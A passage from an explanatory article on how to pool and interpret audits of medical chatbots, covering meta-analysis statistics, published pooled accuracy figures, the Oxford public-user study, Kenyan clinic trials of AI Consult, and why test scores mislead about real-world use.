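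Researchers can put two intervals around the random-effects mean. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the mean itself is. It is the mean ± 1.96 × SE, where the standard error SE is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights. The *prediction interval* shows where the true score of a new study of the same kind would probably fall:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here t is a multiplier from standard tables, about 2 when there are many studies and 3.18 when there are five. As more studies are added, the confidence interval keeps narrowing, but the prediction interval stays about as wide as the spread of the true scores.

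### Five invented studies

Suppose five audits of 100 questions each report scores of 40%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 90%. A fixed-effect model gives more weight to scores with smaller variance, and scores near 100% have small variance, so the 90% study gets 39% of the total weight. The weighted average is about 71%, with a confidence interval of 67% to 74% that contains none of the five scores.

Q is 96.4, but chance alone would produce about 4, so I² is 92.4 / 96.4, or 96%. The between-study variance is 0.042. Its square root is about 0.21, so the true scores typically lie about 21 points from the mean. Because the variance is so large, the five studies get almost equal weights. The random-effects mean is 64%, with a confidence interval of 46% to 83%.

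The prediction interval for a sixth audit runs from −8% to 136%, which includes impossible values because the formula ignores the limits at 0 and 100%. Doing the same calculation with log-odds keeps the interval within those limits and gives about 10% to 97%. Either way, the sixth audit's result could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The 64% is the average of these five studies and little else. Suppose the 40% came from GPT-3.5 on X-ray cases and the 90% from GPT-4 on a licensing exam. Then 64% is not the accuracy of either model on either test. It isn't a patient's chance of getting a right answer either, because the mix of studies is unrelated to the mix of questions patients ask. The average would also rise if three more teams repeated the licensing exam test, even though no chatbot had improved.

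Bigger studies would barely narrow the confidence interval. With 10,000 questions in each of the five studies, it would still run from about 46% to 82%, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between studies. I² would rise from 96% to almost 100% even if the scores stayed the same, because it measures the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. τ or the prediction interval is needed to show how large the variation is.

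### The published averages

Real meta-analyses of chatbot audits look a lot like the invented one. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies in which a model tried to diagnose patients or written cases. The studies covered 17 specialties, used between 6 and 751 cases each, and tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

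Other reviews covered only exams. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) covered 45 studies from 17 countries and regions. *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0* (Jaleel, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) also included the tests that doctors take during specialty training. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 studies.

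| Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Average accuracy (95% interval) | I² | Where a new study might fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takita and colleagues, all models | 83 studies | 52.1% (47.0 to 57.1) | Not in the main text | 5% to 99% (rough) |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 25 | 58% (53 to 63) | 95% | 31% to 85% (rough) |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 | 29 | 81% (78 to 84) | 93% | 64% to 98% (rough) |
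| Jaleel and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 47 | 58.6% (55.5 to 61.7) | 95% | 37% to 81% (rough) |
| Jaleel and colleagues, GPT-4 | 43 | 75.9% (72.7 to 79.2) | 97% | 54% to 98% (rough) |
| Dashti and colleagues, all models | 39 studies | 63.7% (60.3 to 67.1) | 91.5% | 30% to 92% (published) |

Only Dashti and colleagues give a prediction interval in their main text. The rough ranges are estimated from the standard error of the mean. When the results have nearly equal weights, multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of results gives roughly their standard deviation. For Takita and colleagues, that is 2.6 × √83, or about 23 points, and a new study could fall about twice that far from the mean in either direction. The calculation ignores the fact that some papers contributed several models, so it could be well off, but not by enough to make these averages useful for predicting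 the next result.

The dental average is almost the same as the invented one, and it also combines very different tests. Some of the 39 studies used national licensing exams with hundreds of questions, and others used 10 or 20 questions that the researchers had written themselves. Dashti and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the type of question and that readers shouldn't apply them to other tasks or newer models. They still defend the pooling, citing a review of 134 meta-analyses of this general kind with a median I² of 96.9%. They argue that high heterogeneity doesn't by itself invalidate an average that stays stable when they remove one study at a time.

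That check shows that no single study has a large effect on the average. This is unsurprising with 39 studies, and it doesn't show that the studies are similar enough to combine. There is also something wrong with the published check. Removing a study that scored above the average should lower the average, but all the recalculated averages, from 64.1% to 65.7%, are higher than the original 63.7%.

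Takita and colleagues' most quoted result compares models with doctors. Expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate than the models (interval 4.4 to 27.1). Doctors still in training were 0.6 points more accurate, which was not a significant difference, but the interval runs from 14.5 points less accurate than the models to 15.7 points more accurate. A gap of 15 points would matter a great deal in a clinic, so this result doesn't show that the models matched the trainees. Only 17 of the 83 studies included physicians.

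Takita and colleagues tried to explain why the studies differed, and found that factors such as the specialty and the type of task accounted for 45% of the between-study variance. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* suggests that the prompt is one missing factor. Most of the 83 studies didn't report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could split the results by prompt quality.

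All of these averages concern medicine and dentistry. Pooling results in economics would raise the same difficulty, because ChatGPT's score on an introductory microeconomics test in 2023 and the average on Akimitsu's graduate problems in 2026 are close as percentages but have almost nothing else in common.

### Rating the quality of the studies

A meta-analysis normally rates each study's *risk of bias*, the chance that its design pushed the result in one direction. Reviewers of chatbot audits have had to borrow rating tools from other kinds of research, and the ratings are hard to compare.

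Takita and colleagues used a tool for assessing prediction models and rated 63 of their 83 studies (76%) as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and undisclosed training data. Leaving out these studies changed the results little. Liu and colleagues adapted a tool for diagnostic tests and rated only two of 45 studies as high risk for how researchers put the questions to ChatGPT. They marked another 28 as unclear, often because the papers didn't report whether each question was asked in a separate conversation.

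Dashti and colleagues adapted the same diagnostic tool. They rated 22 of 39 studies as high risk for the choice of questions, mostly because the researchers had written their own. They rated all 39 as low risk for how the researchers prompted the model and scored the replies. That rating is hard to believe, because Dashti and colleagues also list incomplete reporting of model settings and versions among the limitations of the evidence.

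Jaleel and colleagues rated studies with a tool designed for studies of treatments. They rated a study of the Japanese licensing exam as having a low risk of bias in every category, but Liu and colleagues had rated the same study as unclear on how it tested ChatGPT. Readers therefore can't use these ratings to pick out the good studies.

### Reviewers who declined to pool

Some teams reviewing the same literature chose not to average the results. Before they began, Huo and colleagues expected studies of health advice to differ too much in subject and design to combine, so they planned a written summary with no meta-analysis. They also did not rate the quality of the 137 studies they included, because they knew of no validated tool for this type of study.

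*Evaluating the Reliability of ChatGPT for Health-Related Questions* (2025) covers 128 studies and gives the same reason for not running a meta-analysis, but it reports a plain mean accuracy of 73.4%. To calculate it, the reviewers converted every grading scale to a range from 0 to 100%. They divided each average grade by the top of its scale, so the lowest grade on a scale from 1 to 5 became 20%. The urologists' average of 4.2 would become 84% by this method, but 80% if the lowest grade counted as zero.

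Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found a mean accuracy of 0.73 across 131 studies, nearly the same as the 73.4% above. They call their figure descriptive and warn that it isn't a formal meta-analysis. The match doesn't confirm the 73.4%, because the overall figure depends partly on the types of score the studies used. The median was 0.85 for studies that used graded scales and 0.72 for those that reported a percentage, so a change in the proportion of the two would move the overall figure without any change in the models. Taking the best model in each study also raised the figure from 0.73 to 0.78.

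### Reviews of reviews

There are now enough reviews that researchers have begun to review them. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, examined 42 systematic reviews with AMSTAR-2, a 16-question checklist for judging how well a review was done. Seven of the questions count as critical. One critical flaw lowers a review's rating to "low", and two or more lower it to "critically low". Forty reviews were rated critically low and the other two low.

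This is limited evidence about the published averages, because the 42 reviews collected professionals' concerns about language models, such as privacy and accuracy, and none of them was a meta-analysis. AMSTAR-2 is also strict. A competent review can fail it by not publishing a plan in advance, and Dashti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't publish one.

A study that three reviews include can look like three pieces of evidence, so Yarar and colleagues also wanted to know how many of the original studies appeared in more than one review. They couldn't work this out because some reviews gave the number of studies they included but didn't list them all. Where the lists were clear, they saw no repeats.

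The usual measure of overlap is the corrected covered area. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection*, a review of reviews on cancer detection, gives the formula:

(N − r) / (rc − r),

where c is the number of reviews, r the number of different studies they include, and N the total when each study counts once for every review that includes it. The result is 0 if no study appears twice and 1 if every review includes every study.

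The meta-analyses of medical exams overlap. At least nine of Liu and colleagues' 45 studies are also among Jaleel and colleagues' 53. With nine shared, the two lists have 98 entries (N) but only 89 different studies (r), so the overlap is 9 / 89, or about 10%. It would be higher for licensing exams alone, because many of the 53 are tests for doctors in specialty training. At least two more papers pool licensing exams: *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) and *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*. The second paper's averages were 56.3% for GPT-3.5 and 82.7% for GPT-4, close to Liu and colleagues' 58% and 81%. Some of that agreement must come from counting the same studies again.

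### Whether pooling by version shows a trend

The best argument for pooling results is that it can show progress even if no single average means much. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) supports this with 207 results from 41 studies. It removed many of the usual differences between studies by accepting only multiple-choice questions in English on the basic medical sciences, preferring text-only sets, and using only the first run with no special prompting. The average score rose from 59.3% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 81.9% for GPT-4 and 90.1% for the models from GPT-4o to o1. The model version explained 54.9% of the variance, and no other factor tested, such as the source of the questions, explained more than 3%.

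They also argue that journals shouldn't lose interest in such tests too soon. If students do badly in a course that uses a chatbot, teachers need to know whether the teaching or the chatbot was at fault.

Studies that gave the same questions to two versions can test the trend without relying on overall averages. When Jaleel and colleagues pooled these comparisons, GPT-4 gave 1.36 times as many correct answers as GPT-3.5 (interval 1.30 to 1.43). The ratio was 1.42 for licensing exams and 1.31 for exams in specialty training. Dividing GPT-4's overall average by GPT-3.5's gives 1.35 and 1.25, respectively. (The article's abstract and results section assign the two GPT-3.5 averages to opposite exam types. The ratios of averages here follow the abstract, which fits the number of studies better.) Both methods show a clear improvement, so the trend on exam questions is real, though the averages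 slightly understate it.

The trend disappears when the questions and grading vary more. *Evaluating the Reliability of ChatGPT for Health-Related Questions* compared all its studies of GPT-3.5 with all its studies of GPT-4 and found no difference (p = 0.96). Differences in the questions and grading scales that researchers used for the two models probably hid GPT-4's improvement on health questions. A fifth of the studies didn't report the version.

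The size of the improvement is also easy to misread. The newest group answered 90% of the questions correctly, about 1.5 times GPT-3.5's 59%. Cheverko and colleagues write that the newest group was more than six times as likely as GPT-3.5 to answer correctly, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which rose from about 1.5 right answers for every wrong one to about 9.

Comparisons between companies are much weaker than those between OpenAI's versions. Microsoft's Copilot had the lowest average of the five companies' newer models in Cheverko and colleagues' analysis (69.4%) and the highest in Dashti and colleagues' (75.3%). The interval around the 75.3% average runs from 14% to 100%, so ranking Copilot first was meaningless. Copilot also runs on OpenAI's models, so it is odd to treat the two as rivals.

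Cheverko and colleagues searched for studies up to 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Their averages of 59%, 82% and 90% can't be extended in a straight line to newer models, because a score can't go above 100%, and a model that gets nearly every exam question right may still do badly on something else. Cheverko and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the 41 studies.

### What can be combined

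Results combine well when the studies differ only by chance. Suppose five teams test the same snapshot of a chatbot with the same prompt, each using 60 different questions drawn at random from one exam bank with an official answer key. Together, their results amount to a single study of 300 questions. If all five had used the same 60 questions, the extra answers would only count as repeated runs of a 60-question study.

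This kind of pooling is rare because it requires knowing the exact model snapshot tested, which most papers don't identify. It would also help if authors published the result for every question, so others could remove duplicates.

Differences between models within a study also combine much better than scores do. If each of the five invented studies had also tested a newer model on the same questions as the older one, the newer model might have scored 52%, 66%, 71%, 83% and 94%. These scores are as scattered as the older model's, but in every study the newer model's odds of a right answer are about 1.6 or 1.7 times as high, so the improvement is about the same in all five. The difficulty of the questions affects both models, so it largely cancels out when they are compared.

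Jaleel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. I² was at least 95% for each version's overall score. For the ratio between versions, it was 49% on the specialty-training exams and 11% on the orthopaedic ones. It was still 85% on licensing exams, possibly because the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 depended on the language of the exam. A plain ratio of correct answers also has a ceiling, because GPT-4 couldn't get 1.36 times as many right on an exam where GPT-3.5 scored above 74%. Comparing odds is therefore better when scores are high.

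A study that tests several models should count only once. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis of patients' risk before surgery, included one study that tested three chatbots on the same 72 patients. The meta-analysis averaged the three results into one before pooling. This avoids counting the patients three times, but the result describes an average of three products that no hospital would use together.

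A *network meta-analysis* uses these differences to rank models that nobody has tested side by side. If one study compares A with B and another compares B with C, the two differences give an estimate for A against C. That estimate is no more reliable than the weaker of the two comparisons. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* reports 82.7% for GPT-4 from 45 results (interval 80.6% to 84.9%) and 82.0% for Claude 3 Opus from one (79.3% to 84.7%). The intervals look about equally narrow, but the one for Claude can't include variation between studies, because there was only one study.

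The effects of changing the questions can be combined in the same way. Liu and colleagues collected seven studies in which GPT-4 took a licensing exam in the original language and again in English translation. GPT-4 did better in English in all seven, by between 0.2 and 8.7 points. Liu and colleagues concluded that translation made no difference to GPT-4 because most of the gains were small, but if translation had no effect, seven results in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The original-language scores ranged from 52% to 87%, and the 52% came from an exam in traditional Korean medicine, so an average of the scores would have been nearly useless. The average gain of about 3 points is a reasonable summary of a small advantage for English.

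Reviewers can list which weaknesses different teams found, and whether they recurred with other models, without using percentages. In Liu and colleagues' review, seven of the eight studies that looked at difficulty found that ChatGPT did worse on harder questions. The exception relied on three medical students' judgments of difficulty. Both studies that tested GPT-3.5 for the effect of question length found that it did worse on longer questions, but none of the three that tested GPT-4 did.

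## What test scores say about use by real people

Even a perfect average of many audits would describe only how chatbots answer researchers' questions. Outcomes for patients with kidney stones also depend on what they tell the chatbot, which parts of its reply they notice and believe, how often each kind of case comes up, and whether a doctor or anyone else checks the decision.

Some invented numbers show how much these steps can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice about a fever and a blocked kidney 95% of the time when it has all the facts, which is the figure an audit would report, but only 40% of the time when the patient doesn't mention the fever. If 70% of patients mention it, the advice will be right for about 79% of all patients (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40). If 70% of those who get the right advice follow it, 55% of all patients will go to hospital as they should. A nurse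 who catches half of the other cases would raise that to 77%.

Doctors learn to draw the facts out of patients because diagnosis often depends on them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 after only reading the referral letter and taking the history. In most audits, the researchers write the history into the question, so the chatbot does not have to ask for it.

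### The Oxford study

The Oxford University study that Reiter praised and Axios used as an example of outdated research tested what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, in groups that matched the make-up of the population.

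Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to renal colic (the pain a kidney stone causes) to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

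The participants then chose a service on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition on the doctors' list was enough for a correct answer.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one model, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model.

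| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which works out to naming one in a little under half of cases.

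The four groups did about equally well at choosing a service, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition. With 600 answers in each group, the study could have missed a gap of five or six points, but not the gain of roughly 20 points that GPT-4o's users would have made if they had done as well as GPT-4o did alone.

### Where the conversation lost information

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own and in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time, so the larger drop was between the conversations and the final answers.

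Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the opening message left out some information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

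The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

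People outside the laboratory also vary in how they treat a chatbot's advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 checked the information against another source and 30 followed it, both smaller shares than for information from search engines. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a good reply often has no effect on what someone does.

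An exam-style test would not have predicted these problems. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, the set of exam questions that Bedi and colleagues also used. For every pairing of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In several pairings, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so subtracting a fixed amount from the exam scores would not have predicted how users did.

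Simulated patients didn't help much in predicting how real people would do, either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, talk to each model and answer the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. But the scenarios they did well on were not the ones people did well on, at least for naming conditions. Their results also varied much less than people's. When a simulated patient tried the same scenario ten times with the same model, it nearly always chose the right service either all ten times or not at all.

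The study has its own limits. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to keep questioning the chatbot than someone in pain. All the scenarios involved fairly common conditions, and a chatbot may help more when the condition is rare and the patient has no idea what it is. With only ten scenarios, a different ten could have given noticeably different figures.

### Whether newer models would do better

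All three models were well out of date by the time the study appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether people would get better results from them.

The study's figures suggest where to expect newer models to improve people's results. Given the full scenario, the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped there. To help people identify conditions, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its main point clearer. The old models alone chose the right service only 56% of the time, so better judgement could help with that choice even if people used the chatbot exactly as before.

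A repeat of the experiment with newer models and real people is hard to find, and the closest work tests newer systems without users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

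*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) is a partial replication with GPT-5.2 and four other recent models from Anthropic and Google. The five scored 63.6% when they had to answer in an exam-style format and 70.1% when they received messages like those a patient might write. Part of the failure therefore came from the format of the test. But researchers wrote the messages, so the study did not test the models with real patients.

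According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed all 98 conversations live. None triggered the safety rules for halting a conversation, but the physicians corrected or added something in up to six. By the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

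Another study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a minimally prompted chatbot with two structured agents that help patients prepare for an appointment. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot's design can solve the problems in the Oxford conversations. It can't show whether patients prepare better with a chatbot than without one, because everyone in the study had one.

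### Doctors and students working with models

Health professionals know which facts matter, so less of a chatbot's test performance should be lost when they use it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with a model to clinicians working alone. Only ten met their criteria.

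Two of the ten studies measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large harm or a large benefit. The interval is this wide mainly because the usual correction for having only two studies multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96. With 1.96, it would have run from about 1.0 to 2.5, which is still compatible with no effect.

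In two studies that used a combined score for diagnosis and treatment, using a model raised clinicians' scores by 4.9 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval for a new study ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Clinicians saved no time overall. Their written notes improved, but the rate of factual errors was still about 26% to 36%. Clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

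*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the same pattern in earlier trials with physicians. In one, GPT-4 performed strongly on its own, but physicians who could use it reasoned no better than those with their usual resources. A later trial, which revealed the facts of each case in stages, found a modest gain.

Some trials have found large gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases with or without a model. Those with a model listed the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

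The students had every fact of the case in medical language, so they could pass it all on to the model, and they knew too little about the disease to strongly disagree with its answer. The Oxford participants had to turn symptoms into a message and already had their own ideas about common illnesses. These differences may explain both results, but this is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

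### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The most thorough evidence from daily practice comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers have to open a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

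In an earlier version of the tool, the officer had to click a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that officers used this version in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months of 2024, so an audit of the model's advice would have missed the other 53.2%. Penda then made the tool run automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the notes. It also preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model, because advice that arrives after the officer has explained the treatment is awkward to act on.

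*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the new version of the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These percentages, combined with the number of visits needed to avoid one error, imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%.

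Those are large improvements for a tool that only checks notes. But among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent check would be useful.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, though some Penda staff also took part. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and death. A panel of physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases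 counted as treatment failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

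NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and listeners could not tell from it that the AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

The tool did improve the officers' work. When the panel reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Better notes may not have led to healthier patients partly because neither group had many treatment failures to prevent. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is about enough to detect a fall from 2.0%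 to 1.75%, by the formula for comparing two models with an allowance for patients who share an officer.

The officers' reactions to the tool may also have limited its effect. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. An audit of the alerts alone would have given the tool an excellent score without measuring how often officers followed its advice.

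Some of the same researchers also produced a more conventional test. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), physicians graded the answers that five models and Kenyan clinicians gave to 507 written cases, without knowing who had written which. The five models don't include GPT-4o, so readers can't compare one model's score on this test with its results in the clinics. Studies that test one model both ways in the same setting would be very useful.

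### Law students and a decision about money

Some good trials have tested chatbot use in law, though they measure the quality of written work and not what happens to clients. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing which had been done with GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

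Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the other was Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, like the tools Magesh and colleagues tested. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tasks included an email to a client and a legal memo. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 had not reliably done.

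This is consistent with the high error rates that Magesh and colleagues found. They graded single replies to deliberately hard queries, while a student in the trial could correct or discard a bad reply before handing in a memo. The trial still can't show how often a false citation would have reached a court. The participants were students, and a busy lawyer might check less.

Schwarcz also co-wrote a later study, a trial with about 100 students that looked at whether AI weakens learning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that newer tools raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and that students who used AI early on understood the legal principles just as well later.

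*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on how people decide what to give away. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

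The study had 572 participants, including the advisers, which left roughly 145 in each group. That is enough to detect an effect of about a third of the usual spread between people, but not a much smaller one. A decision about donating to charity has no right answer, so the result can't show whether a chatbot would help someone choose a pension. It does show that a reply people like may not change what they do, which matters for audits that grade replies by preference.

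### How rare these studies are

Chen and colleagues counted 4,609 clinical studies, of which only 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials with data from real patients. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 296 of their 11,628 records (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of those, 208 were observational studies, in which researchers don't assign anyone to a group, and 84 were randomised trials.

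The counts of 19 and 84 differ partly because Bin Tareaf and colleagues included records up to June 2026, nine months later than Chen and colleagues, and partly because they didn't require data from patients. A trial with students and written cases, such as the one in rheumatology, could therefore be among the 84 but not the 19. The 2.5% understates how often researchers who test a model use a strong design, since the 11,628 records include reviews and commentaries.

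The share peaked at 3.3% in the second quarter of 2025 and had fallen back to 2.5% a year later. But because the literature is growing so fast, that 2.5% is still about 59 studies, more than all the papers Bin Tareaf and colleagues found for the first quarter of 2023. Medical question answering, the area closest to the chatbot audit, had nine such studies among 835 records.

Studies of tools in daily use were even rarer at first. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) found only four by April 2025. One randomised 2,164 outpatients to see a nurse with or without a chatbot's help. Patients had to repeat their questions in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and 14.4% without it. In another, clinicians received drafts of replies to patients' messages and used 20% of them on average. They spent no less time on their inboxes but felt less burdened,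 and an audit of the drafts could not have predicted either result.

### From knowledge tests to practice tests

Most of what researchers know about how chatbots perform in practice comes from tests that imitate real use. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, sorted 39 medical benchmarks into 21 that test knowledge, 15 that test practice and three that mix the two. Leading models scored between 84% and 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Scores on practice tests were mostly between 45% and 69%, and scores on safety were between 40% and 50%.

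Those ranges are less comparable than they look, partly because the tests covered different models. The tests also use different kinds of score, so Gong and colleagues did not pool the results. The leading model's 60% on HealthBench, for example, is the share of marking criteria it met, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A fairer comparison comes from a study they cite, in which accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the model had to get the same sort of information through conversation.

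Better models have since narrowed the gap on some of these tests. In the *Nature Medicine* comparison of general models and medical tools, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% on 500 HealthBench tasks, though these were a subset and the scoring may have differed. Gong and colleagues reasonably conclude that exam scores are misleading guides to clinical readiness. But a model could do well on every practice test they list and still fail with real users, because most of those tests don't involve real users either.

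### Which way audits mislead

An audit overstates how well a chatbot will do in real use if the researchers do part of the user's job. For example, researchers may write questions that include all the relevant facts in the right words, but the Oxford participants left out symptoms. The participants also picked the wrong suggestion from the chatbot's replies, a mistake that an audit misses if its graders read the whole reply and already know which suggestion is right. The overstatement is probably largest for members of the public who ask about their own health, because nobody checks the conclusions they reach.

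Audits understate what a chatbot can do when they test an old or small model, turn off its tools, or force it to choose an option when it would normally ask a question. They also understate the value of a tool whose users can catch its mistakes. About 4% of AI Consult's red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, but the reviewers found no serious patient harm they could trace to the tool.

The same study can have some errors that raise its score and others that lower it, and they don't necessarily cancel out. The urologists tested GPT-5.4 Mini with low reasoning effort, which probably lowered its score of 83%, and they wrote the questions themselves, which probably raised it. They could get closer to the figure they want by asking 40 patients in the waiting room to discuss their own stones with the chatbot on their phones, then asking each of them what they now plan to do. Two specialists who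 know the patients' records could grade the plans. The margin of error would be about 15 points either way, but the result would measure what patients take away from the chatbot.

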